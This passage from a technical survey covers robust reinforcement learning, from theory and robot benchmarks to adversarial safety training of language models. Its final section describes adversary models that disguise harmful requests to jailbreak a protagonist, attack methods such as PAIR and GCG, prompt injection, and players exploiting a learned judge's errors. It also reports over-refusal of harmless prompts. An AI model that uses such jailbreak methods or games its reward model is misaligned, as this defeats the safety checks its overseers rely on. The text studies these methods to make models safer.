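Lu and colleagues remove the obstacle by assuming that the lowest robust value of any state is zero. This holds, for example, if the environment has a fail state that gives no reward and has no exit, such as when a robot has fallen and cannot stand up. The worst model then sends the agent to a state where its decisions no longer matter, so the learner does not need data from that state. Under this assumption, the worst-case average over next states equals 1 − σ times the average over the worst 1 − σ fraction of nominal outcomes.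 The latter average is a CVaR, which the learner can estimate from nominal data. In the earlier example with values of 10, 6 and 0, the worst 90 per cent of outcomes average 6.44, and 0.9 × 6.44 again gives 5.8.

Their algorithm, OPROVI-TV, explores with upper and lower bounds much as ARRLC does. It needs about

SAH² · min(H, 1/σ) / ε²

episodes, so the cost again falls as σ grows. At σ = 0, it equals the ordinary cost. A designer can't simply add a fail state to a problem that lacks one, because the worst model could then use it and the robust values would change. Some problems have one naturally. In the inventory problem that Lu and colleagues analyse, an emergency state plays this part.

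He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction*, replace the assumption with a measure of difficulty. For each policy, step and state, they divide the probability of being in that state at that step under the worst model by the same probability under the nominal model. The largest ratio, C, is 1 in an ordinary MDP and infinite in the two-state example. They prove that their algorithm's regret grows as √(CK) for total variation, chi-squared and Kullback–Leibler sets, and that no algorithm can improve on this dependence on C and K. Their hard examples have C = 2²ᴬ, which is about a trillion with 20 actions. In a small test problem, the learned policy got worse as C increased, as the theory predicts.

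*Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2025) reports that chi-squared and Kullback–Leibler sets need no such assumption, because rarely visited states do not affect them. Its bound for chi-squared sets is H⁵(1 + σ)SA/ε² samples, but this bound cannot hold in general. Suppose a robot is sliding down a slope of 40 stages. At each stage it reaches safety with probability 1/2 and otherwise slides further. At the bottom it must choose between two unfamiliar actions, one of which earns a reward, though safety is worth more than anything there. A chi-squared set with σ = 1 includes the model in which the robot always slides, since shifting all the probability to one of two equally likely outcomes gives a chi-squared divergence of exactly 1. The worst model in the set therefore always takes the robot to the bottom, which the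 nominal model does about once in a trillion episodes. Each further stage doubles the number of episodes needed to reach the bottom once on average, so no polynomial in H can bound the samples needed. The example does not contradict the paper's bound for Kullback–Leibler sets, which contains the factor exp(2H²), but that factor is already about 10⁸⁷ at H = 10.

### Features and policy gradients

To get beyond tables, theorists describe each state and action by d known numbers, called features, and assume that the transition probabilities are linear in them. The number of states then drops out of the bounds. According to *Distributionally Robust Online Markov Game with Linear Function Approximation* (2025), the best online regret bound for a single agent is

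dH · min(1/σ, H) · √K,

on the assumption that the data cover the whole feature space. The lower bound is smaller by a factor of √H, or 10 at H = 100. *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (2026) applies linear features to games with several players, both with a generative model and online.

Lu and colleagues also studied a tabular setting with both uncertain transitions and an opponent that has B actions. Regret then grows as min(H, 1/σ) · HS√(ABK), again assuming that the lowest value is zero. They point out that the opponent and the uncertain environment cannot be treated as one adversary, because the environment's worst case, unlike the opponent's choice, can depend on the agent's current action.

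Policy-gradient theory more closely resembles the methods used on robots. *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) uses gradients to train the policy and an adversarial transition model, while keeping a separate cost within a limit. With exact gradients, the error falls as 1/T after T iterations, or exponentially if the objective includes a bonus for randomness. With sampled gradients, reaching an average regret of ε takes about 1/ε³ samples, so halving the regret takes eight times as many.

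*Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) analyses a double loop that takes gradient steps on both the policy and the transition dynamics. With exact gradients, the error shrinks by a constant factor per iteration. When the gradients are estimated from samples, the sample bound is about 1/ε² for the final policy and 1/ε³ for the average regret.

Convergence proofs of this kind often rely on gradient dominance, meaning that a policy with a small gradient is nearly optimal. Several papers had established such a property for particular classes of robust MDP. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) presents counterexamples, hardness results and sufficient conditions for the property to hold.

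### Why the bounds do not cover deep training

None of these upper bounds applies to RARL, action-robust DDPG or the other deep methods. The most obvious reason is the size of the problem. Dividing each of Hopper's 11 observation components and three motor commands into ten levels gives 10¹¹ states and 1,000 actions. With 1,000 steps per episode and an error of 100 in the return, SAH³/ε² is about 10¹⁹ episodes, whereas EPOpt trained a useful Hopper policy with 48,000. The table bound doesn't account for similar states calling for similar actions, which neural networks exploit. The linear bounds use this similarity, but they require fixed features in which the transitions are exactly linear, and a network's features change as it trains.

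ARRLC and OPROVI-TV count visits, add the bonuses that their proofs prescribe, and solve the estimated problem exactly after every episode. Deep methods instead explore with random noise and take a few gradient steps on networks that may settle on poor solutions. Action-robust DDPG therefore uses the same Bellman equation as ARRLC but lacks its guarantee. The policy-gradient proofs assume that the inner loop finds a nearly worst-case model, which a learned adversary may fail to do.

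The uncertainty sets also fit physics simulators badly, because they don't represent errors such as a torso that is a kilogram too heavy. A chi-squared or Kullback–Leibler set around a physics engine's single next state contains only that state, however large σ is, because both distances are infinite for any model that allows an outcome the nominal model rules out. A total variation set is too broad, since it lets the robot jump to any state with probability σ.

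The lower bounds do carry over, because they hold for every algorithm. A network trained only on undisturbed episodes has no data from states that only the worst model reaches, and must extrapolate to them. An adversary that pushes the robot during training, as in RARL, can supply some of this experience.

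## Comparisons across methods, on benchmarks and robots, 2020 to 2026

Most reported gains come from researchers who evaluated their own new method on tests they chose, against competing methods they set up. When researchers compare several methods on the same test, the gains are often smaller, and the ranking depends on the kind of test.

### Three kinds of test

The most common test is a sweep, which runs the trained policy at many values of mass, friction and similar constants, each held fixed for a whole episode. Xu and colleagues note that researchers widely test deep robust methods this way on MuJoCo tasks. Another test adds random disturbance, such as noise in the motor commands. The hardest test freezes the policy and trains a new adversary against it.

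A high score on one of these tests is weak evidence of a high score on the others. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, tested simulated humanoids under random disturbances and under a learned attack with the same limits. Policies trained with domain randomisation succeeded in 94.4 per cent of runs under random disturbances and in none under the learned attack.

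A policy that withstands an adversary can still perform poorly when the robot's physical parameters change. Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *RRLS*, trained Hopper policies by the NR-MDP method, where the adversary blends its action into the policy's. The policies scored an average of 3,140 against the adversaries from their training, but only 6 at the worst setting in a sweep of friction and body masses. A newly trained adversary might have lowered the first score, but an adversary that only alters motor commands cannot make the robot's torso heavier.

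### Controllers with a guarantee

Donti, Roderick and colleagues (2020), in *Enforcing Robust Control Guarantees Within Neural Network Policies*, compared RARL with controllers that provably stay stable if the disturbance stays within a known bound. They describe the system by

dx/dt = Ax + Bu + Gw,  with |w| ≤ |Cx + Du|,

where x is the state, u the control and w the disturbance. Standard robust control supplies a linear controller and an energy-like function V(x) = xᵀPx, which this controller shrinks at a rate of at least k whatever the disturbance does:

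dV/dt ≤ −kV.

In each state, the actions that meet this condition for every permitted w form a convex set. A neural network outputs an action, and a final layer moves it to the nearest point in the set. Here the worst w can be computed from a formula, so the inner problem can be solved without a search.

For the system dx/dt = x + u + w, with |w| ≤ 0.5|x|, V = x² and k = 1, the worst disturbance at x = 1 is 0.5. Then dV/dt = 2(1.5 + u), which is at most −1 only if u ≤ −2. The layer therefore changes a network output of −1.5 to −2 but leaves an output of −3 unchanged.

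Donti and colleagues tested five simulated systems, including a cart-pole, a quadcopter moving in a plane and a small power grid. For each policy, they used a separate network as the adversary and re-optimised it every ten steps to maximise the loss over the next 40 steps. The table gives the average loss without and then with this adversary (lower is better). The two columns on the right show results with the projection layer, one using a planner that knows the dynamics and the other using PPO.

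| System | PPO | RARL | Robust linear controller | Projected planner | Projected PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random system, D = 0 | 21 / unstable | 27 / unstable | 253 / 1009 | 69 / 1111 | 33 / 2321 |
| Random system, D ≠ 0 | 82 / unstable | 147 / unstable | 199 / 1900 | 69 / 1855 | 80 / 1669 |
| Cart-pole | 7.2 / 172.1 | 8.3 / 41.2 | 10.2 / 42.2 | 9.7 / 50.0 | 8.4 / 16.3 |
| Quadcopter | 7.7 / 137.6 | 12.2 / 63.1 | 13.8 / 64.8 | 11.0 / 25.7 | 8.3 / 26.5 |
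| Power grid | 0.61 / unstable | 0.67 / 2.17 | 0.73 / 0.99 | 0.61 / 7.68 | 0.61 / 8.91 |

An ordinary linear controller became unstable on all five systems, and the planner without the projection layer became unstable on four. RARL failed only on the two random systems. On the cart-pole and the quadcopter, it did about as well under attack as the robust linear controller, and on the power grid its loss was less than a third of either projected network's. The stability guarantee doesn't ensure a low loss. In another test, which limited the disturbance's total energy, every method stayed stable and the ordinary planner had the lowest loss under attack, so robust training isn't always necessary.

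The guarantee requires a bound on the model error, and none of these systems had more than six state variables. The projection can also slow training. On the random system with D ≠ 0, projected PPO took about 19 hours to train and plain PPO took less than two. With D = 0, the projection is a simple formula and added little time. Donti and colleagues did little tuning, so RARL might do better with settings chosen for each system.

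### The Robust RL Suite

RRLS, the Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite, contains six MuJoCo tasks with set ranges for up to three physical constants. Some ranges are very wide, such as 0.1 to 3.0 for Ant's torso mass, which is normally 0.33. Zouitine and colleagues trained five methods, all built on TD3, on five of the tasks for 5 million steps with ten seeds, then tested them on an even grid over three constants. The table gives the return at the worst grid point, then the average over the grid.

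| Task | TD3 | Domain randomisation | RARL | NR-MDP | M2TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −124 / 2600 | 20 / 7501 | 960 / 4651 | −745 / 4198 | 2323 / 5577 |
| HalfCheetah | −546 / 2351 | 2211 / 6170 | −212 / 207 | −819 / 1389 | 2032 / 4001 |
| Hopper | 69 / 733 | 245 / 1688 | 170 / 276 | 6 / 340 | 274 / 1193 |
| Humanoid standing up | 64577 / 100533 | 64887 / 110940 | 67821 / 104765 | 48318 / 92972 | 71901 / 109598 |
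| Walker | 114 / 2965 | 1318 / 4611 | 360 / 2493 | 16 / 1501 | 2214 / 4311 |

M2TD3, which uses gradients to search for the worst constants, has the best worst-case return on four of the five tasks, and domain randomisation has the best average on all five. But M2TD3's worst-case lead over domain randomisation is clear only on Ant. On Walker the lead is slightly under two standard errors, and on Hopper and the humanoid it could easily be due to chance.

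RARL has a higher worst-case return than TD3 on all five tasks, but a lower average return on three of them. Its worst-case return is higher than domain randomisation's on Ant and the humanoid, and lower on the other three tasks. Zouitine and colleagues reverse this comparison in their text. NR-MDP has a lower worst-case return than TD3 on every task.

The test suits M2TD3 because the ranges come from the experiments of its inventors, whose code Zouitine and colleagues also used, and the constants stay fixed during an episode, which matches an assumption of M2TD3. The ranges include extremes that no method handles well. The best worst-case return on Hopper is only 274, whereas an ordinary policy can get over 3,000 on the standard robot. There may be no policy that could do much better at those extremes.

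### Randomness in place of an adversary

An alternative view is that robustness needs no explicit adversary. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the family that includes SAC, maximises reward plus a bonus for the entropy of the policy's actions. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, proved that maximising this objective already trains policies to be robust to certain disturbances.

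The argument is simplest for changes to the reward. Suppose an adversary may replace each action's reward r(a) by r̃(a), provided that

log Σ exp( r(a) − r̃(a) ) ≤ ε,

where the sum runs over actions. Against a policy that picks a with probability π(a), the most harmful choice is r̃(a) = r(a) − log π(a) − ε. The policy's expected reward is then

E(r) + H(π) − ε,

where H is the entropy. Since ε is a constant, the policy that maximises reward plus entropy also maximises the worst case. With two actions worth 2 and 1 and ε = 1, always taking the better one guarantees a reward of 1. The maximum-entropy policy takes it 73 per cent of the time and guarantees 1.31.

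The result for changed dynamics is weaker. Let J be the maximum-entropy objective, with a bonus weight of 1. For positive rewards and episodes of T steps, Eysenbach and Levine prove that

min over p̃ of J(π; p̃, r) ≥ T · exp( J(π; p, r̄) ),  where r̄ = (1/T) log r + H(s′ | s, a).

Here p is the training dynamics, p̃ is the adversary's dynamics, and the last term is the entropy of the next state. The set of permitted p̃ excludes dynamics that make likely transitions much rarer on average. This set grows with the policy's entropy, so a larger entropy bonus protects against larger changes in the dynamics. In an example with Gaussian noise, the adversary can widen the noise and shift the next state by an amount that grows with the square root of its budget.

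This inequality gives only a lower bound, so raising the right-hand side need not raise the true worst case. The agent must also train on the pessimistic reward r̄ rather than r, and r̄ is hard to compute unless the noise is the same everywhere. Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that their proof does not cover H-infinity or Kullback–Leibler sets. The proof also assumes that the next state has finite entropy, which rules out a deterministic physics engine with continuous states. The theorem therefore does not strictly apply to the MuJoCo tests that researchers often cite as evidence of SAC's robustness.

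Experiments with maximum-entropy training are encouraging. In a test across a range of masses, with five seeds, training with a large entropy bonus was at least competitive with PR-MDP and NR-MDP. In a peg-insertion task, Eysenbach and Levine searched for the most harmful displacement of the hole. Only the maximum-entropy policy still succeeded at 1.5 to 2 centimetres, and at larger displacements neither it nor the policy from standard training succeeded. These results are consistent with the gains from Langevin noise without an adversary. But randomness doesn't protect against every kind of disturbance, since plain SAC performed poorly on most robots when given false observations.

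Too much randomness also does harm. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) shows that the entropy bonus can make training fail on tasks that need precise actions. *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies the control of two chaotic systems under observation noise. Increasing the bonus kept improving robustness on one system, but past a certain point it reduced robustness on the other. The size of the bonus therefore needs tuning, as an adversary's force limit does.

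### A humanoid on real stairs

The humanoid study's policies also ran on a real robot, the Unitree G1. The adversary can falsify sensor readings, distort the map of the terrain, and alter motor commands and torques. At each step it also chooses whether to attack. Its reward rises when the robot falls, tilts or shakes and drops with each attack, so it learns to wait for vulnerable moments, such as the transition from flat ground to stairs. Training alternates between the adversary and a pre-trained motion policy, using PPO for both.

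In simulation, Zhang and colleagues compared this selective adversary with one that attacks at every step. As they raised the attack limits, policies trained against the constant attack became overcautious and eventually did worse in undisturbed conditions than policies trained with domain randomisation. Policies trained against the selective attack lost performance more slowly. The penalty needed tuning, because when it was too high, attacks became so rare that the training no longer helped.

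On the real robot, they made 20 attempts on each terrain.

| Training | Slopes | Stairs | Gravel | Sand | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 55% | 45% | 70% | 70% | 80% |
| Selective adversary | 90% | 85% | 90% | 90% | 95% |

Overall, the robot succeeded in 90 of 100 attempts with adversarial training and 64 with domain randomisation. The gains on gravel, sand and grass are only three or four successes each, but those on slopes and stairs are harder to explain by chance. In a separate test, the robot followed a 48-second dance to the end with adversarial training, but lost its balance after 26 seconds with domain randomisation.

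This is some of the best evidence that adversarial training helps on hardware. But repeated attempts with one policy cannot show how much the result depends on the training run, and Zhang and colleagues do not report variation between runs. They also did not test the constant attack on the real robot, so the evidence for attacking selectively comes only from simulation.

### A small aircraft in simulation

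*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (Marquis, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2025) applies RARL to a detailed simulation of a 4.9-kilogram aircraft that follows looping paths in wind. The adversary changes six aerodynamic coefficients, within limits on size and rate of change based on flight data. The main baseline uses random changes within the same limits.

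Four policies were trained per setting, and each was tested in 1,000 flights. The test adversary had been trained against a separate, conventional controller, so none of the policies had encountered it before and none had an advantage.

| Training | Iterations | Mean path error (m) | Average maximum error (m) | Control effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 100 | 4.76 | 8.50 | 6.67 |
| Random changes | 500 | 4.94 | 8.81 | 5.16 |
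| Adversary | 100 | 5.83 | 10.85 | 5.56 |
| Adversary | 500 | 4.21 | 6.46 | 5.01 |

Adversarial training was worst after 100 iterations and best after 500, so a study that stopped at 100 would have reached the opposite conclusion. After 500 iterations, each of the four adversarial policies had a lower mean error than any of the four trained on random changes. If the methods were equally good, this would happen by chance once in 70 comparisons. The adversary's updates doubled the amount of simulation, but extra training is unlikely to explain the gap, because training on random changes did not reduce path error between 100 and 500 iterations.

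In an example flight, the adversary mostly kept the coefficients at their limits. Random jumps between extreme values might therefore work nearly as well as the adversary, but Marquis and colleagues did not try them. Under adversarial changes, a policy trained for 1,000 iterations also had a lower mean error than the conventional controller, 2.77 metres against 5.96. Marquis and colleagues flew no real aircraft, and they caution that other formulations could give different results.

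### Larger comparisons in 2026

The broadest controlled comparison, *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, October 2026), tested 14 robust and 6 standard algorithms across 220 altered settings, with five seeds and 20 episodes per setting. Half of the settings test online methods and half test methods that learn from recorded data. On a scale where a random policy scores roughly 0 and a good reference policy 100, the robust group led by 10.3 points under the mildest changes and 5.1 under the largest. Some of this lead may come from stronger underlying algorithms, because the two groups use different mixes of them.

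The disturbance a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it did best. Domain randomisation with SAC led the online methods under changed dynamics, as expected, but also under delays. ATLA with memory and a smoothness penalty, which trains against false observations, led under both false observations and disturbed actions. When several disturbances acted together, the returns of this ATLA version and the best offline method both fell to less than half their normal levels.

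The main grid barely measures worst-case robustness. Its scores are averages, and only eight of the 220 settings use adversarial disturbances. These disturbances follow fixed rules, such as opposing the chosen action, and none comes from a newly trained adversary. This design favours domain randomisation over methods that train for the worst case.

Chen and colleagues also found that policies that perform well can still behave unsafely. In a simulated drawer-opening task, PPO with domain randomisation succeeded 99.6 per cent of the time but exceeded the joint-strain limit in every episode. SPiDR, a method with a safety constraint, matched that success rate and stayed within the limit in 84 per cent of episodes. On a simulated G1, the two policies with the highest returns survived only about a quarter of episodes when their commands took effect late.

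*Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) adds to the evidence that the performance of domain randomisation depends on the range of variation used in training. A narrow range often improved on training without variation, while a broader one could reduce the gain. In a finger-spinning task, the narrow range worked well even in test settings outside it. Comparing an adversarial method with domain randomisation over a single, badly chosen range can therefore make the adversarial method look better than it is.

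### Seeds, settings and the worst case found

Few of these studies have enough training runs to detect modest gains. If the standard deviation of returns between runs is 20 per cent of the mean, about 32 runs per method are needed for a 10 per cent gain to equal two standard errors. The studies used ten at most, and the variation in RRLS was often larger. For example, the standard deviation of M2TD3's worst-case return on Walker was 60 per cent of the mean.

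Equal treatment is also hard to define. Chen and colleagues gave each algorithm its own prescribed training budget, which suits its design but leaves the amounts of training unequal. RRLS gives every method the same number of steps, which can disadvantage one that learns slowly against an adversary, as the aircraft results show. Using the same settings for every method favours those the settings happen to suit, while tuning each method separately favours the one with the most settings to try.

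Every measured worst case is only the worst that the test found, whether it used a grid or a learned adversary, so a policy may survive simply because the search was poor. Of the controllers compared here, only those with a guarantee like that of Donti and colleagues avoid this problem, and that guarantee covers only stability within the assumed bounds.

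## Language models trained against learned adversaries, 2023 to 2026

Researchers have used the same max-min objective to make language models safer. The protagonist is the model under training, and the adversary is usually a second language model that writes prompts. The adversary sends a prompt x, the protagonist writes a response y, and a third model scores the result. This third model is either a safety classifier or a reward model, a network trained to predict which responses people prefer. With r(x, y) for the score, the objective is

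max_θ min_ω E( r(x, y) ).

Most versions of the game last for a single exchange, and the protagonist sees the adversary's prompt before responding. If the protagonist could store a separate best response for every prompt, one policy would be best against all adversaries. A neural network cannot do this because training on some prompts changes its responses to others, so the adversary's choice of prompts matters.

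The players can also take shortcuts in text that they cannot take when the adversary applies forces to a robot. The adversary can write nonsense or drift from the harmful request it was meant to disguise, and the protagonist can refuse everything. Either player can exploit errors in r, which is learned. Practical methods therefore keep the adversary close to ordinary language and to the original request, reward it for variety, and mix harmless prompts into training.

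### Copying what worked

Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *MART*, used supervised training rather than policy gradients. Both players started from LLaMA, a model with 65 billion parameters. Each round had three steps:

1. The adversary wrote new prompts modelled on those that had succeeded in the previous round.
2. The protagonist responded, and two reward models scored each response for safety and helpfulness.
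3. The adversary trained on the prompts that had drawn unsafe responses, and the protagonist trained on its own responses that had scored well on both counts.

After four rounds, the share of unsafe responses on a separate set of adversarial prompts had fallen from 31.4 to 4.8 per cent according to the safety reward model, but only from 17.2 to 8.0 per cent according to human annotators. The reward model had also selected the training data, so part of the improvement it measured is probably overfitting to its errors. Helpfulness scores fell by 3 to 4 per cent on one test and hardly changed on another.

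The adversary's success rate was 30 per cent in the first round, then 32, 20 and finally 10 per cent. Ge and colleagues stopped there because too few successful prompts remained to train on. An adversary that was never updated was worse at finding weaknesses and at making the protagonist safer.

### Paying the adversary for variety

In *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games*, Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained two separate models with PPO, alternating between 200 steps for the protagonist and 400 for the adversary. They gave the adversary a bonus for prompts that differed from its earlier ones in wording and meaning. In their theoretical analysis, an adversary without a bonus of this kind ends up repeating the single worst prompt.

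The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts that led to a harmful response on three test sets. The second row is ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains on a fixed set of prompts.

| Training | Anthropic red-teaming | BeaverTails | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 30.2 | 34.2 | 37.5 |
| RLHF | 10.9 | 8.3 | 24.1 |
| Learned adversary | 9.3 | 7.8 | 21.9 |
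| Learned adversary with variety bonus | 4.5 | 3.4 | 14.4 |

The learned adversary adds little until it also has to vary its prompts. Zheng and colleagues left helpfulness tasks to later work.

They also prove that the players approach a Nash equilibrium at a rate of order 1/√T after T rounds. The proof assumes that each player solves its update exactly, starts from a uniform distribution over all text, and plays the average of its policies from every round. The practical algorithm starts from trained models, takes approximate steps and returns only the last pair of policies. The mirror-descent guarantee for GANs also applied to the average iterate rather than the last one.

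### One model in both roles

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a single network for both players, with different instructions for each. (This is a different Liu from the one who studied faulty actions.) The adversary rewrites a harmful request to disguise it, or a harmless one to make it look suspicious. The protagonist earns reward for harmless responses, for refusing harmful prompts and for answering harmless ones, and the adversary gets the negative of this reward. The adversary also earns a bonus if its rewrite stays as harmful or harmless as the original. Each player first writes out reasoning that the other cannot see.

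Each update uses exchanges from both roles and normalises rewards separately for each role. Training took about 200 updates on requests from the WildJailbreak data set, half of them harmful, with a 7-billion-parameter classifier as judge. Liu and colleagues also mixed in supervised examples of ordinary conversation.

Their most useful baseline trains only the protagonist, on fixed prompts and with the same conversation examples. The table shows the percentage of disguised harmful prompts that drew a harmful response from the original model, the model trained on fixed prompts, and the model trained through self-play.

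| Model | WildJailbreak | DAN | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 86.6 / 65.5 / 53.9 | 51.7 / 32.8 / 33.0 | 26.5 / 19.3 / 17.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 86.4 / 56.6 / 48.9 | 39.0 / 21.4 / 22.2 | 27.8 / 15.9 / 16.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 74.2 / 50.5 / 37.2 | 21.7 / 10.4 / 10.6 | 13.1 / 8.4 / 6.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 67.5 / 25.9 / 21.4 | 54.0 / 23.0 / 23.9 | 25.9 / 13.7 / 14.4 |

Training on fixed prompts accounts for most of the improvement. Self-play does consistently better on WildJailbreak, the source of the training requests, and is 1 to 6 points better on a fourth test, WildGuardTest, but it has no advantage on DAN. The fixed prompts were undisguised requests, so the comparison cannot show whether the adversary needed to learn or whether rewriting the requests without learning would have worked as well.

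The effect of self-play on ordinary helpfulness depends on the test. Without the conversation examples, self-play cut the 14B model's score on AlpacaEval, which compares its responses with those of a stronger model, from 36.9 to 21.0. With them, the score was 38.1, but accuracy at following explicit instructions fell from 80.4 to 74.3 per cent, and on Llama from 77.3 to 69.3 per cent. Removing both the private reasoning and the conversation examples avoided nearly all of this loss in accuracy on the 14B model, but on Llama it led the protagonist to refuse 47 per cent of harmless prompts that only looked suspicious.

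### What the equilibrium guarantee covers

Liu and colleagues justify self-play with a theorem that if the players reach a Nash equilibrium, the protagonist responds safely to every prompt. The protagonist scores −1 for an unsafe response and between 0 and 1 for a safe one, and refusals count as safe. If some prompt drew an unsafe response, the adversary could send it every time and hold the protagonist to −1. But the protagonist could get at least 0 by refusing everything, so the players would not be at an equilibrium.

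This works if each prompt has one fixed response, but language models normally sample their responses at random. Suppose there are only two prompts. The best possible response to prompt A is a refusal, worth 0, while prompt B has a safe answer worth 1. The adversary always sends A, and the protagonist refuses it. If sent B, the protagonist would give the safe answer half the time and an unsafe answer worth −1 the other half, so B is also worth 0 on average. Neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, so this is an equilibrium, even though half the responses to B would be unsafe. For random responses, the theorem guarantees only that the average score on each prompt is not negative.

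"Safe" also means safe according to the reward model. If that classifier misses a kind of harm, the language model can produce any amount of it at equilibrium.

Unlike the game in the theorem, the implemented game includes rewards for correct formatting and faithful rewriting. Liu and colleagues treat these as constraints on the permitted policies and say that the same guarantee holds. However, one of their example constraints forbids refusing harmless requests, which rules out the refuse-everything policy that the proof relies on. An additional assumption, that some permitted policy is safe on every prompt, would repair the proof.

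The theorem also does not show that training reaches an equilibrium, as the researchers acknowledge. Because one network plays both roles, each gradient step changes both players. The measured results fall far short of the guarantee. During training, the protagonist's responses to its own adversary were harmless nearly 100 per cent of the time, but the finished 14B model still responded harmfully to 37 per cent of the WildJailbreak prompts. A separate attack spread over several turns succeeded on 66 per cent of the behaviours tested, compared with 76 per cent before training. Robot policies trained against a single adversary were similarly weak against a different one.

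### Separate players with different goals

Sharing one network can also weaken the adversary. In Liu and colleagues' runs, the Llama adversary refused to write a quarter of its attacks, apparently because its safety training carried over, while the Qwen adversaries almost never refused. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue for separate networks partly for this reason.

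The AdvGame method also avoids a zero-sum reward, which would let the adversary win by making the protagonist produce gibberish. Instead, the adversary wins on a harmful request only if the protagonist complies, and on a harmless one only if the protagonist deflects, so it gains nothing by causing gibberish.

The adversary and protagonist networks learn at the same time. For each request, the adversary writes two prompts and the protagonist writes two responses to each. A judge model picks the better of each pair, and training makes the preferred text more likely relative to the other. The prompts and responses come from running averages of the two networks, which change more smoothly than the networks do.

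On Qwen2.5-7B, AdvGame cut harmful responses from 31.6 to 4.7 per cent on HarmBench and from 69.6 to 8.5 per cent on WildJailbreak. The self-play model scored 16.8 and 41.1 per cent on the same tests. Against PAIR, an attack that repeatedly revises its prompt based on the model's responses, AdvGame's harmful response rate was 7.2 per cent and the self-play model's was 37.2 per cent. Against GCG, which uses unreadable strings, the self-play model did slightly better, at 23.4 per cent to AdvGame's 25.3. AdvGame trained for up to 48 hours on 16 graphics cards, while a self-play run took 2 to 4 hours on four cards of the same type, so these results are weak evidence of which game is better.

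General knowledge scores hardly changed, but compliance with harmless prompts that look suspicious fell from 100 to 94.4 per cent for Qwen and from 98.8 to 69.9 per cent for Llama. Llama's drop of 28.9 percentage points is more than the slight loss that Paulus and colleagues describe.

They also removed parts of the method one at a time. These are the percentages of harmful responses on Qwen:

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
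|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| Adversary learns only the output format | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| Judge scores each response separately | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| No running averages | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

The adversary in the second row still rewrites prompts but is not trained to attack, which gives a comparison that the self-play experiments lacked. Training it to attack helps, but less than a reliable judge or smoother data. When the judge scored responses separately, both players' rewards improved during training but test results got worse, as one would expect if the players were exploiting the judge's errors.

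Paulus and colleagues argue that the game has a unique equilibrium. Their argument relies on the protagonist having one best response to each prompt, whatever the adversary does. But that response depends on whether the original request was harmful, and the protagonist sees only the rewritten prompt. If harmful and harmless requests can be rewritten into the same prompt, the best response depends on how often the adversary rewrites each kind into that prompt.

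### Weak and repetitive adversaries

In robotics, the adversary often learns faster than the protagonist. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that with language models the protagonist learns faster, because deflecting a weak attack is easier than inventing a good one. They therefore train the adversary alone first, then alternate between training the two, switching every ten steps. *MAGIC* (2026) also trains its adversary before alternating, using supervised learning on examples of adversarial prompts.

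In Bullwinkel and colleagues' experiments, leaving out this preparation raised the average rate of harmful responses on WildJailbreak from 21.8 to 32.1 per cent over three seeds, and the standard deviation from 5.4 to 16.9. With so few seeds the average difference is uncertain, but the larger spread suggests that some runs went badly. Alternating at every step made little difference to the rate (22.9 per cent).

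A larger adversary also produced a safer protagonist. A Qwen2.5-7B protagonist responded harmfully to 8.1 per cent of HarmBench prompts when trained against a 7-billion-parameter adversary, and to 4.7 per cent when trained against a 14-billion-parameter one. But its compliance with harmless prompts that look suspicious fell from 95.6 to 88.8 per cent. These figures are not comparable with AdvGame's because the judges differ. Before adversarial training, the same Qwen model scores 18.8 per cent on HarmBench with this judge and 31.6 per cent with AdvGame's.

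Repetition was harder to prevent. When Liu and colleagues trained an adversary against a frozen protagonist, 86 per cent of its attacks used one tactic. In self-play no tactic made up more than 30 per cent of attacks, presumably because the protagonist learned to resist whatever the adversary overused. Bullwinkel and colleagues also trained both sides, but their adversary still settled on a few ways of framing requests. They tried two methods that keep the choice of words random, but one helped only slightly and the other left the dominant strategy unchanged, since many wordings can express one strategy. They suspect this lack of variety is why their protagonist still responded harmfully to about a quarter of DAN prompts.

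An obvious remedy is to train against a population of adversaries. Liu and colleagues cite 2025 work that uses population-based training to protect language-model agents from prompt injection, which is the hiding of hostile instructions in material an agent reads.

### Attacking the reward model

A reward model can itself be the protagonist. In RLHF, a language model that trains for too long starts to exploit the reward model's errors, so its score rises while its responses get worse. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, look for these errors in advance. Their adversary writes responses to ordinary prompts and earns

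R₁(x, y) − λR₂(x, y),

where R₁ is the reward model under attack and R₂ is another one. This applies only if R₁ rates the response above the average for that prompt; otherwise the adversary gets a large penalty. With λ = 10, a response that scores 1 on R₁ and −2 on R₂ earns 21, while one that scores 3 on both earns −27. The adversary therefore looks for responses that only the target overrates.

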